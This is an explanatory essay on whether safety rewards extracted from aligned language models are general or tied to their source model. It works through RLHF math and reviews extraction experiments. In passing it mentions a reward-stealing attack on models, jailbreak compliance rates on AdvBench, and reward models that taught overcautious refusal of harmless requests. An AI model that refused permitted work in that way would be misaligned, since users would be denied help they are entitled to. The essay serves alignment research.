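# Whether a safety reward extracted from an aligned model is general or specific to that model

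## What a safety reward is and how it is extracted from a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, which makes it good at continuing all kinds of documents, including harmful ones. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, such as one for instructions to make a poison. The part of this later training that deals with harm is called safety training. A model that has gone through safety training is an aligned model. The same model before safety training is the base model, which much of the literature calls the reference model.

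A safety reward is a number given to a prompt and response together, and it is higher the safer the response is. Safety training usually uses such a score, but only the developers know which one they used, and everyone else sees only the finished model. That model behaves roughly as if it were maximising some such number, and several research groups have tried to estimate the number from the model's outputs, its probabilities or its internal activations (the lists of numbers the network computes on the way to its next token). The estimate is called an extracted reward, and the aligned model it comes from is called the source model.

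If an extracted reward captured what makes answers safe, researchers could use it to train or audit other models. But it might equally have captured the habits of its source model, such as how it usually phrases refusals. A reward is general if it correctly ranks responses for models, wordings and harms it was not fitted on. The source-specific part of a reward is the part that changes when the reward is extracted from another model trained for the same aim. Most extracted rewards presumably have both general and source-specific parts, so the dispute is largely about how much of each they contain and whether that can be measured.

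### Reward models and the penalty for drifting

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a model on good example answers. Second, they sample pairs of answers to the same prompts, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train a reward model on their choices. Finally, in the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. For safety, people judge the answers for harmlessness, and a classifier or another language model can replace them.

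An explicit reward model is a network with a separate output that scores a response directly. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. The probability that a person prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first response's reward is higher by 4.33, a value that appears again below, the probability is 98.7%.

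Reward models make mistakes, and a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a penalty for drifting from the base. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, developers take the responses that the model now produces, find the logarithm of the ratio of each response's current probability to its probability under the base, and average the results. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model puts weight on responses that were improbable under the base. Developers multiply it by a positive constant β and subtract the product from the reward, so a large β keeps the model close to where it started.

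### From the reward to the model, and back

Write x for the prompt and y for a response. B(y | x) is the probability of that response under the base model, A(y | x) its probability under the aligned model, and R(x, y) the safety reward. Logarithms are natural ones. Training then looks for the A that maximises, on average over prompts and over responses drawn from A itself,

R(x, y) − β log( A(y | x) / B(y | x) ).

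This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it line by line. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the task into minimising the average of log(A/B) − R/β. Since R/β is the logarithm of exp(R/β), it can move inside the fraction, which gives the logarithm of A divided by B × exp(R/β). That denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses. It only fails to add up to one, and dividing it by its own total repairs this. Call the total Z(x):

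Z(x) = the sum over all responses y of B(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β).

Up to a term in Z(x), on which A has no influence, the quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between A and the rescaled distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only if the two distributions coincide. So the ideal aligned model is

A(y | x) = B(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, the ideal aligned model is the base reweighted by exp(R/β). Every response keeps the probability it had, times a factor that rises with its reward, and Z(x) brings the total back to one. Taking logarithms and solving for R gives the formula on which extraction rests:

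R(x, y) = β log( A(y | x) / B(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, since such rewards imply the same preferences and the same ideal model. Dropping the Z(x) term leaves β log(A/B), the implicit reward.

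All of this describes an ideal case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates the objective from the algorithm that approximates it. Real training takes a limited number of steps on a limited set of prompts, so the log-ratio of an actual pair of models reflects the optimiser as well as the reward. The formula also cannot recover the reward of a response that has zero probability under the base model, because that probability stays at zero whatever the reward.

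Training without the penalty is a harder case. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero throughout, on the grounds that an anchor to the base model hinders the exploration its reasoning training needs. At β = 0, the ideal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, however small their advantage, so the probabilities would not reveal the size of R. One can still compute a log-ratio for such a model, but the derivation gives no reason to read it as the reward. The paper is about reasoning, not safety, but a safety reward added to such a run would raise the same problem.

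### Two bases and one reward

An invented example shows what dividing by B does. Suppose β is 1 and a model can only refuse or comply with a harmful prompt. A lax base model refuses with probability 0.2, and a cautious one refuses with probability 0.6. Both then go through ideal safety training on the same reward, which scores refusing 4.33 higher than complying.

The reweighting formula multiplies the odds of refusing by exp(4.33), or about 76. The lax base's odds rise from 0.25 to 19, a refusal probability of 0.95, and the cautious base's odds rise from 1.5 to about 114, a probability of about 0.99.

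| | Lax base | Cautious base |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing before training | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability of refusing after training | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Log-odds of refusing after training | 2.94 | 4.74 |
| Log-odds of refusing before training | −1.39 | 0.41 |
| Difference | 4.33 | 4.33 |

A researcher who has both models in each pair can divide each aligned model by its own base, which gives the correct reward of 4.33 both times. A researcher who has only the aligned models and infers the reward from their refusal rates gets 2.94 and 4.74. The cautious model then appears to have learned a reward about 60% stronger, though the training was identical. The difference of 1.79 between the two wrong figures is exactly the difference between the two bases before safety training, so this method mistakes the base's existing habits for a safety reward.

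Dividing by the other model's base does no better. Dividing the lax model's aligned version by the cautious model's base gives 2.54, and dividing the cautious model's aligned version by the lax model's base gives 6.12.

Even when calculated correctly, the implicit reward of a single response can't be compared across model pairs, because the calculation drops Z(x). The implicit reward of refusing is 1.56 for the lax pair and 0.50 for the cautious pair, so a rule such as "anything above 1 is safe" would classify the same refusal as safe for the first pair and unsafe for the second. The difference between the rewards for refusing and complying can be compared across pairs.

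### Three routes of extraction

The most direct method is to compute the log-ratio itself, which requires no fitting but does require token probabilities from both models. One runs the prompt and response through each model, adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, subtracts the base model's total from the aligned model's, and multiplies by β. If β is unknown, so is the scale of the reward, but the ranking of responses to a prompt does not depend on it. "Direct Preference Optimization" by Rafailov and colleagues uses the same expression to train a model on human preferences, and so needs no separate reward model.

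The formula applies to two models even if neither was trained from the other. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, any model counts as the reward-tuned version of any other for some reward. They use this to compare Google's Gemma models with Meta's Llama models. So finding an implicit reward is not evidence that a training run used it.

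Christian and colleagues also found that a token can have a high log-ratio even when both models would almost never write it. A token with probability one in a billion under the base model and one in a million under the aligned model has a log-ratio of 6.9, well above the 4.33 of the example. To make the scores usable, they multiply each token's log-ratio by the average of its two probabilities, but the weighted number is no longer the R of the formula.

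The second route, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward an agent pursues from how it behaves. It comes from robotics and control theory, and for language models it can work from text alone, without probabilities. For each prompt, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mixes one response from the aligned model with several from the base model, and trains a separate network to give the aligned model's response the highest score. The best possible network would score each response at log(A/B) plus a constant for the prompt. The method therefore estimates from samples what the log-ratio route computes directly, with β absorbed into the scale.

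*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) sets a weaker requirement. It pairs a non-toxic response from the aligned model with a toxic one from the base model and fits a score that ranks the non-toxic response higher, using a loss that counts wrongly ordered pairs double. The score is a weighted sum of the base model's activations on the response. Many different scores could rank the pairs correctly. The pairs also depend on an outside judgment of which responses are toxic, so a score could separate them by capturing that judgment even if the aligned model had learned something slightly different.

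The last route computes the score from activations. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (2025), by Deng, Bai and colleagues, builds on the observation that safe and unsafe responses tend to fall in different regions of a model's activation space. The method feeds the model a prompt with a response and records the activations at the last token, the only position that can attend to the whole text. A linear classifier at each layer separates safe from unsafe responses, and a small gate weights the classifiers' outputs and combines them into one number. The labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public data set of safety preferences. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) uses a similar reward during training, based on the distance of the activations from regions marked as safe, unsafe or in need of a rethink.

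A score of this kind may not be an extracted reward in the strict sense. Deng and colleagues start mainly from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had undergone no safety alignment and so had no earlier safety reward to recover. Their classifiers test whether its activations contain enough information to reproduce other people's safety labels. Activations can encode the difference between safe and unsafe even if the model's behaviour doesn't follow it. Activation scores still belong in the discussion because they take little compute, people do train on them, and it is just as unclear whether they carry over to other models. Deng and colleagues leave open the question of generality across domains.

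### Three things that "overfitting" can mean

When someone objects that an extracted reward "overfits", the complaint could be any of three, and they call for different tests.

In the simplest sense, an extracted score overfits when it ranks the response pairs it was fitted to correctly but does little better than chance on new pairs from the same model and the same sort of prompt. Testing on held-out pairs reveals this, and more data or a simpler score will usually fix it. The aligned model itself can also overfit. Joselowitz and colleagues expect this of their model, given its size and the small data set, and a perfectly faithful extraction would then reproduce the fault.

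A score can also depend on surface cues, which are words, phrases or formats that accompany safe responses in the fitting data but don't make a response safe, such as an opening apology. Held-out pairs won't reveal this if they contain the same apologies, but paraphrasing the responses or putting the apology in front of a harmful answer will. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues on a related problem, in which fine-tuning on worked examples taught a model to navigate streets by compass directions. Its accuracy per step improved on that task but fell from 80.8% to 1.3% on instructions that used left and right. A held-out test that also used compass directions would have shown only the improvement.

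Such cues may have been in the original reward. Beigi and colleagues study models whose reward models favoured length or blanket refusal. If the original reward favoured length, an extracted reward that favours long answers is accurate. An extracted reward can be accurate about its source without being general, and vice versa, so success at one shouldn't count as success at the other.

The remaining possibility is that the score reflects properties of the source model. Such a score does well on new pairs and on reworded ones, but changes when it is extracted from another model trained for the same aim. The figures 2.94 and 4.74 in the example differ for this reason. They involve no memorised samples or misleading phrase, and even unlimited data from the same two aligned models would not change them. The problem can be detected only by extracting the score from a second source model.

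The categories sometimes overlap. For example, one developer's stock refusal sentence is both a surface cue and a property of the source. If several developers train on the same public preference data, the rewards extracted from their models could all reflect a cue in that data, so agreement between sources does not by itself show that a reward is general.

### Where specificity gets in

The base, the sampled outputs, the reader and the prompts can each introduce particulars of one model or experiment into an extracted reward.

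In practice, it may not be obvious which model to use as the base. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) takes the supervised fine-tuned model as its reference in the first round of training and the previous checkpoint in later rounds. Dividing the final model's probabilities by those of the supervised fine-tuned model therefore gives the combined change from all rounds, while dividing by those of the previous checkpoint gives only the change from the last round. Both are valid and answer different questions, but an outsider may have access to only one of the two checkpoints.

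Extracting a reward from sampled outputs introduces error because an aligned model rarely gives unsafe responses. The cautious model in the example complies slightly less than once in a hundred attempts. A sample of a hundred responses has about a 42% chance of containing no compliance, which would make the estimated gap infinite. One compliance gives an estimate of 4.19 and two give 3.49, while the true value is 4.33. The lax model complies about five times in a hundred, so its estimate is steadier. Sampling alone can therefore produce different extracted rewards from two models with the same reward, and the error is largest for the model that refuses most reliably.

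The reader is the frozen network whose activations serve as features for the extracted reward. It may be the source model, its base, or an unrelated model. Because the reward is a linear score over these activations, it cannot capture a distinction that the reader does not represent, even if the source model clearly acts on that distinction. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference data and found that they still ranked values differently depending on whether they started from Llama or Gemma, which is some evidence that the choice of reader matters. Those networks could adjust during training, whereas a frozen reader cannot, so the reader's influence is probably at least as large.

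The log-ratio method has no reader, but it depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the weakness of implicit rewards on reworded responses to this dependence.

The prompts determine where the score has been checked. If every prompt in the fitting data invites an insult, the data don't constrain how the score ranks answers about explosives, so that ranking comes from the reader or from chance. The choice of prompts can also favour the source model. If a researcher collects the requests that one model refuses, the data will reflect that model's standard of harm, and a second model with a different standard will look worse on those prompts even if its training was just as sound.

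## The case that an extracted reward is general

All of these sources of error could turn out to be small. An extracted reward may be mostly general because developers mostly want the same thing from safety training. They use different data and code, but they all want a model that won't help with poisons, abuse its users, and so on. If their training works at all, their rewards should put most responses in roughly the same order, because each is meant to measure the same property. Much of the remaining difference between two aligned models then comes from their bases, and the log-ratio divides the base out. In the example of the lax and cautious models, it gave 4.33 both times.

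If this view is right, a reward extracted from one model should also work on another, which is easier to test. This follows from the same formula. Let A₁ and B₁ be an aligned model and its base, and let B₂ be another base. Under ideal training, A₁/B₁ equals exp(R/β) times a factor that depends only on the prompt. Multiplying B₂ by A₁/B₁ and rescaling therefore gives exactly the model that the same safety training would have produced from B₂. In the example, applying the lax model's factor of 76 to the cautious base gives the same refusal probability as the cautious model's own training.

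The last step of the argument is that a weighted sum of frozen activations is simple, so it has limited room to store one model's quirks. If another model becomes safer when trained on such a score, that is hard to explain unless the score captured something about safety. This step is probably the most persuasive, but it also most needs checking, because a score can make a model safer by rewarding a surface cue, and the "other" model in the experiments is often the source model's own base model.

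### A target in the data rather than in the model

A theory by Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) supports the idea of a shared target. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, they argue that common alignment methods estimate a divergence between the distributions of safe and unsafe responses in the training data. A divergence, such as the KL divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

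Their starting point is a known way of rewriting the KL divergence between distributions P and Q. It is the highest value that the expression

(average of T over samples from P) − log(average of exp(T) over samples from Q)

can reach, over all possible scoring functions T. A good T scores samples from P high and samples from Q low, and the less the distributions overlap, the higher the value that the best T achieves. Haldar and colleagues take P to be the safe responses and Q the unsafe ones, and they put the implicit reward, β log(A/B), in the place of T. Adjusting the model to maximise the expression then aligns the model and estimates the divergence at the same time. They call the resulting method KLDO. They also show that two existing methods, KTO and BCO, which learn from single responses labelled good or bad, do the same for two other divergences (total variation and Jensen–Shannon).

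Write S(y | x) for the probability of a response in the safe data and U(y | x) for its probability in the unsafe data. For KLDO and BCO, Haldar and colleagues find that the ideal aligned model is the base multiplied by (S/U)^(1/β) and rescaled. Taking logarithms gives

β log(A/B) = log(S/U) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

No term on the right-hand side describes the model. On this account, the implicit reward, given by the log-ratio, depends only on the training data, so any two models that learn perfectly from the same data should yield the same reward, whatever their architecture.

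Under KTO, however, the ideal model drops every response that is less common in the safe data than in the unsafe data and keeps the others, so its log-ratio shows only whether a response is less common in the safe data, not by how much. Two models trained on the same data with different methods can therefore give different log-ratios. For DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, Haldar and colleagues prove only a bound, though they expect it to behave like the other methods. This gap matters because the theory treats DPO as equivalent to standard RLHF, which was used for the safety training of most source models in extraction studies.

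A bigger problem is that the developers' choice of data defines S and U. In Haldar and colleagues' data, the safe response to a harmful prompt is always a predefined refusal, a short apology followed by a statement that the model cannot assist. A model can get a high S/U ratio on harmful prompts just by favouring that wording. Five models trained on these data might well agree with one another only because they all learned this surface cue.

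The theory also implies that safe and harmful prompts should be separated in any model that has had this kind of training. The paper proves that a classifier built from the ideal model's response probabilities always labels prompts correctly, although the classifier averages over the responses that suit the prompt's true label, so it already uses some of the information it is meant to predict. Experiments then tested the idea on the activations of five base models, each trained separately with four methods. The Bhattacharyya distance between the activations for safe and for harmful prompts, which grows as the two clusters overlap less, rose in 19 of the 20 cases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it went from 1.17 to 11.77 under BCO.

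The distance shrank in only one case, Mistral-7B trained with DPO, where it fell slightly from 2.10 to 2.02. DPO also barely changed the distance in Gemma2-2B, from 1.14 to 1.20. The DPO version of Mistral-7B complied with 87.69% of the adversarial prompts in AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, compared with 1.92% for the KLDO version. These results fit the theory fairly well, since DPO is the method that the theorem doesn't cover. Across all the trained models, a larger distance was associated with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.44).

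So training with the methods the theorem covers pushes safe and harmful prompts apart in quite different models. But Haldar and colleagues measured each model in its own activation space and never applied one model's dividing line to another. The base models also partly separated the prompts before any safety training. And the clusters are made up of prompts, while a safety reward has to rank responses to the same prompt. Two models can both separate a question about poison from one about pasta and still rank two answers to the poison question differently.

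### Recovering a known toxicity reward

A more direct test is to train a model on a known reward and then try to recover that reward as if it were unknown. Joselowitz and colleagues tried this for toxicity. They used the 70-million and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of small open models built for interpretability research.

They began with versions of both Pythia models fine-tuned for one round on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations. The known reward came from a toxicity classifier, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the Jigsaw collection of online comments. They trained both Pythia models against this classifier by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Then they fitted their linear score on the frozen base with a max-margin loss, under which non-toxic text has to score higher than toxic text by a set margin. For the smaller model, the margin was 5 and a wrongly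 ordered pair counted five times as much. For the larger model, both numbers were 10. Each round of fitting drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500.

The extracted scores had a reported accuracy of 84.15% for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model in classifying sentences as toxic or non-toxic, though the abstract claims up to 85%. The error analysis in the appendix implies lower accuracy on the 500 held-out sentences. The 70M score correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones, an average of 74.6%. The 410M score correctly classified 74.0% and 95.2% respectively, an average of 84.6%.

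The last step was to train the fine-tuned models again, using the extracted score as the reward. The table gives the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings, over 15 random seeds. The "poor" scores come from a second extraction, which used text from badly trained models.

| Reward used in training | Pythia 70M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model only) | 12.38% | 23.65% |
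| True reward | 6.71% ± 0.37 | 22.16% ± 1.16 |
| Good extracted score | 6.15% ± 1.02 | 22.29% ± 0.55 |
| Poor extracted score | 16.51% ± 3.24 | 23.60% ± 0.46 |

The 70M result looks impressive because the extracted score halved toxicity, just as the true reward had. The 410M result is weaker evidence because the true reward hardly reduced toxicity, which left little for the extracted score to match.

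For the general view, though, it matters a lot that the 1,500 sentences are Jigsaw comments with toxicity labels. Joselowitz and colleagues use the non-toxic comments in place of a well-aligned model's output and the toxic ones in place of an unaligned model's, and they describe the aim as learning from "perfect demonstrations". If that description is complete, they could have fitted the good scores without running the aligned model. The scores would then be toxicity classifiers on the base model's activations, much like those of Deng and colleagues, and their accuracy would be evidence about what the base model represents.

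The pattern of errors also suggests that the extracted reward is general. On the held-out sentences, the 410M score matched the labels about 84.6% of the time but matched the true reward only 72.0% of the time. In 14.6% of cases it was right where the true reward was wrong. One would expect a score recovered from the aligned model to match the true reward more often than it matched the labels, since reinforcement learning conveyed the labels only through the true reward, including its mistakes.

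The poor scores came from text that models had actually written. The 70M version classified every sentence as non-toxic, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced set, and the 410M version caught only 18.4% of the toxic sentences. The reinforcement learning behind these scores had barely changed the models' toxicity, so there was little reward to find, and the results are not really a failure of the method.

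The paper's clearest example of recovering a reward from a model's own outputs is a toy experiment in its appendix, where a model completes sentences with an adjective. Before reinforcement learning, 151 of 500 completions were toxic adjectives, and afterwards none were. A score fitted on 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic outputs reached a precision of 0.73 (the share of its positive calls that were right) and a recall of 0.92 (the share of true positives it found). So a reward can be extracted from behaviour when training has clearly changed that behaviour, at least when the reward amounts to a list of words.

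Joselowitz and colleagues also reworded some sentences by hand. Paraphrasing a long, polite comment barely changed the true reward, from 5.21 to 5.28, but lowered the 410M score from 18.28 to 7.75, which is still on the non-toxic side. Deleting the insult from a short complaint raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13 and the 410M score from −8.74 to −2.27, which is still on the toxic side. These are single examples, but they suggest that the 410M score gets the direction right and depends more on wording than the true reward does.

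Even if one ignores the labels, the retraining doesn't test whether the reward transfers across model sizes or families. Each score is computed from the activations of a base Pythia model, and the model that improved was a fine-tuned Pythia of the same size. The paper reports no run in which a score from the 70M model was used to train the 410M model or a model from another family.

### Five rewards rebuilt from sampled responses

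Beigi and colleagues avoid the problem with labels because IR³ compares responses that the two models generated. They took a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as the base, aligned it separately with five known reward models, and tried to rebuild each reward from samples alone.

Their network has to pick out the aligned model's response, y⁺, from a set that also holds four base responses. The loss is

−log( exp(R(x, y⁺)) / the sum of exp(R(x, y)) over all five responses ),

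so it falls when the aligned model's response gets a larger share of the total. The reason this recovers a reward is a short piece of probability. Suppose someone shuffles the five responses and asks which one the aligned model wrote. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it was a given response is proportional to that response's probability under the aligned model times the probability of the other four under the base. Dividing by the probability of all five under the base leaves A/B for the response in question. In the ideal case that is exp(R/β)/Z(x), and Z(x) cancels as usual. The best possible guesser therefore needs only the reward, and training a network to guess well pushes its scores towards the reward.

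In their introduction, Beigi and colleagues claim a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every configuration, and win rates within 2 points of 50% for retrained models against the originals. Their results are a little weaker. The rank correlations range from 0.81 to 0.89, and the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, range from 45.8% to 49.2%, which is more than 4 points below 50% in the worst case. For the reward they label as a safety reward, the correlation is 0.86 and the win rate is 47.8%. These results are still good, since the base model wins 18.2% of comparisons before any retraining, and a model trained to imitate the aligned model's responses wins 38.5%.

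This result supports the general view less than it seems to, because the retraining starts from the same Llama-2-7B base that supplied the comparison responses. The network estimates log(A/B) for that particular B, and the reweighting formula guarantees that training B on an accurate estimate gives back A, whatever A is. If the original training had also made the model use more semicolons, an accurate estimate would include that preference and the retraining would restore it. A win rate near 50% is evidence that the estimate is accurate about its source, but a completely source-specific reward could score just as well.

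In an appendix test that comes closer to a change of model, Beigi and colleagues repeated the extraction with Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B as the "backbone" and got correlations of 0.89, 0.88 and 0.89. They describe the backbone as the model whose features the reward network uses, which would make it the reader. If so, changing the reader made very little difference, which somewhat weakens the worry that a reader distorts the reward. But they also call the result evidence that the method works with different foundation models, so they may have rerun the whole experiment with each one. In either case, they did not train a model from one family on a reward extracted from another.

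There is some evidence that the useful part of a reward can be separated from its surface cues. In one study, researchers broke the rebuilt reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns. For a model that refused too often, they found 19 features that scored unusually high on examples of needless refusal. Seven tracked stock refusal templates, seven tracked hedging, and five tracked phrases that invoke safety. Penalising these features in a further round of training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

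Something useful survived when the stock phrases lost their reward, as one would hope if the reward has a general core. But the result also means that the reward as first extracted depended a fair amount on phrasing. The clean-up also relied on labelled examples of the fault (around 100 to 500 are needed, according to Beigi and colleagues), so it would not catch a cue that nobody had thought of.

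### Carrying a log-ratio to a larger model

The experiments closest to the portability test take the log-ratio from a small pair of models and apply it to a larger one. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) does this without training the large model. At each step, the method multiplies the large base model's probability for every possible next token by the ratio of the small aligned model's probability to the small base model's, then rescales the results to sum to one. This applies the rule B₂ × A₁/B₁ from the start of this section one token at a time.

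The test that bears most on safety used two copies of Llama-2-7B trained with DPO, one on helpfulness data and one on harmlessness data. Their log-ratios were blended in varying proportions and applied first to the 7B base and then to the 70B base. In both cases, changing the blend smoothly shifted the balance between helpful and harmless answers. The 70B version gave more helpful answers at the same rate of harmful ones, as judged by GPT-4. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B differ in size and have separate weights, so shared weights cannot explain this result.

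They also found that log-ratios from large aligned models improved helpfulness more than those from small ones, which fits the general view less well. If a log-ratio held only the shared target, the size of the source model would not matter. The small models may have learned the target less well. Either way, part of the extracted reward varied with the source model, even within one model family and one developer's training recipe.

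Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, carry out the transfer during training. They adjust the large model so that γ times its log-ratio relative to its starting point matches the small pair's log-ratio on the same responses. In their dialogue experiment, the small pair was Qwen2-1.5B before and after DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and the large model was Qwen2-7B. The resulting model beat a Qwen2-7B trained directly with DPO, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The small pair determined the direction of the change, but the researchers chose its strength by setting γ to 0.1, so a perfect fit would make the large model's log-ratio ten times the small pair's.

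The main result is that Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard rose from 39.70 to 49.60. Arena-Hard measures the general quality of answers, so the gain shows that a log-ratio can transfer preferences between models of different sizes, but not whether it can transfer safety.

All of these transfers stayed within a family:

| Small pair that supplied the log-ratio | Larger model that received it |
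|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B and Llama-1 7B | Llama-1 65B |
| Llama-2-chat 7B and Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
| Falcon-instruct 7B and Falcon 7B | Falcon 180B |
| Qwen2 1.5B, after and before DPO | Qwen2 7B |

Mitchell and colleagues more or less had to use models from one family, because multiplying probabilities token by token makes sense only if every model uses the same list of tokens. Models from different families usually split text differently. The loss that Zhu and colleagues use compares whole responses, which each model could in principle score with its own tokenizer, but they didn't try this.

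A reward based only on a surface cue can also transfer between models. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on an artificial reward that scores a summary 0 if its length falls between 20 and 30, and −1 otherwise. They trained Qwen2-1.5B on this rule and applied the resulting log-ratio to Qwen2-7B, which then kept to the length range about as well as a Qwen2-7B trained on the rule directly. A safety log-ratio that transfers could therefore reflect an understanding of harm, a habit of opening with an apology, or both.

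### Crossing to an unrelated model

The next step is to extract a reward from one model family and use it on another. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* that a single recovered reward affected models from several families.

If that holds up, it is hard to argue that an extracted reward captures only the quirks of its source model. It still wouldn't show what carried over, because a score that mostly detects refusal phrasing could also affect many model families if their models refuse in similar words.

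None of the experiments by Joselowitz, Beigi, Mitchell, Zhu and their colleagues extracts rewards from two unrelated models trained for the same aim and compares them. The experiments also mostly don't test the reward across different kinds of harm. Joselowitz and colleagues fitted and tested only on toxic language, and several of the other results use the Helpful and Harmless data, which mix many kinds of harm without separating them.

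## The case that an extracted reward is tied to its source

The opposing view starts from how the reward is fitted. Any score that separates the safe samples from the unsafe ones lowers the loss, and a superficial cue can do that about as well as an understanding of harm. Suppose 90% of the safe responses in a data set open with an apology and only 10% of the unsafe ones do. A score based only on the apology would rank 90% of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half. Information about actual harms, such as poisons, would only help with the remaining 10%.

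People who hold this view expect that, at every stage of extraction, the score will pick up wording, style or preferences that the base model already had. They expect it to fail wherever these no longer correlate with safety.

### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

Razin and colleagues worked out how this happens for implicit rewards. They compared two rewards computed from the same language model and trained on the same preference pairs with the same loss. The explicit reward was a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the response, and the implicit reward was the log-ratio. They then examined how one training step on one pair changes the reward of another response.

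Write h(y) for the activations at the end of a response, y⁺ for the preferred response in the training pair and y⁻ for the rejected one. If the activations themselves stay fixed, the explicit reward of a new response changes by a positive number times

h(new) · ( h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) ),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The new response gains reward if its activations line up better with those of the preferred response than with those of the rejected one. Activations reflect meaning fairly well, so a paraphrase of the preferred response should gain too, even if the two share no words.

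The formula for the implicit reward compares every token of the new response with every token of the training pair and weights each comparison by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are identical but can be negative when they differ. It is most likely to be negative when each token would have been a natural choice in the other's place, as with synonyms.

Suppose a model answers a question with one of four words, and a training step that favors "yes" over "no" raises the raw score of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1. The probabilities of the four words must still add up to one.

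| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.400 | 0.432 | +0.077 |
| sure | 0.300 | 0.293 | −0.023 |
| no | 0.200 | 0.177 | −0.123 |
| never | 0.100 | 0.098 | −0.023 |

The implicit reward changes by β times the last column. "Sure" means the same as "yes", but it loses exactly as much reward as "never" does. More training on this pair would never raise the implicit reward for "sure" above that for "never". Razin and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations stay fixed and every response is one token long, an implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens with exactly 50% accuracy, however good the activations are. An explicit reward trained on the same pairs can rank the unseen tokens correctly if the activations separate them.

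In real training the activations change as well, so the proof doesn't show what happens in practice. Razin and colleagues therefore trained all the parameters of four small models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred answers agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2%.

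A score of 2% is stranger than a score of 50%, because the implicit reward nearly always preferred the wrong answer. The choice of paraphrases may have contributed, since the agreeing ones begin with "My response would be" and half of the rejected templates in training begin with "My judgement". A reward that had learned to penalise an opening "My" would rank these pairs backwards. The experiment used only two agreeing and two disagreeing paraphrases, so it shows that the failure can be almost total, but not how common it is.

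### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic comparison using six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with three random seeds for each. They trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of chat responses judged by GPT-4. For some tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses in 200 test pairs; other tests used mathematics and code. The table gives average accuracy.

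| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward was more accurate in every paraphrase comparison, for all six models and all three seeds. When the subject changed, the implicit reward did as well or better.

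I expect a reward that depends on wording to lose more when the wording changes. The chat results on this are less clear than they look.

Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by about the same amount (6.5 points for the explicit reward and 6.7 for the implicit), while translation into French lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more (10.7 points against 3.0). The implicit reward was already 10.6 points behind before any rewording. Razin and colleagues reply that fresh test responses are themselves new wordings of familiar content, so the initial gap counts as well. That is reasonable, but both rewards had ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, and a fall from there to 64.6% could also be ordinary overfitting to a small data set.

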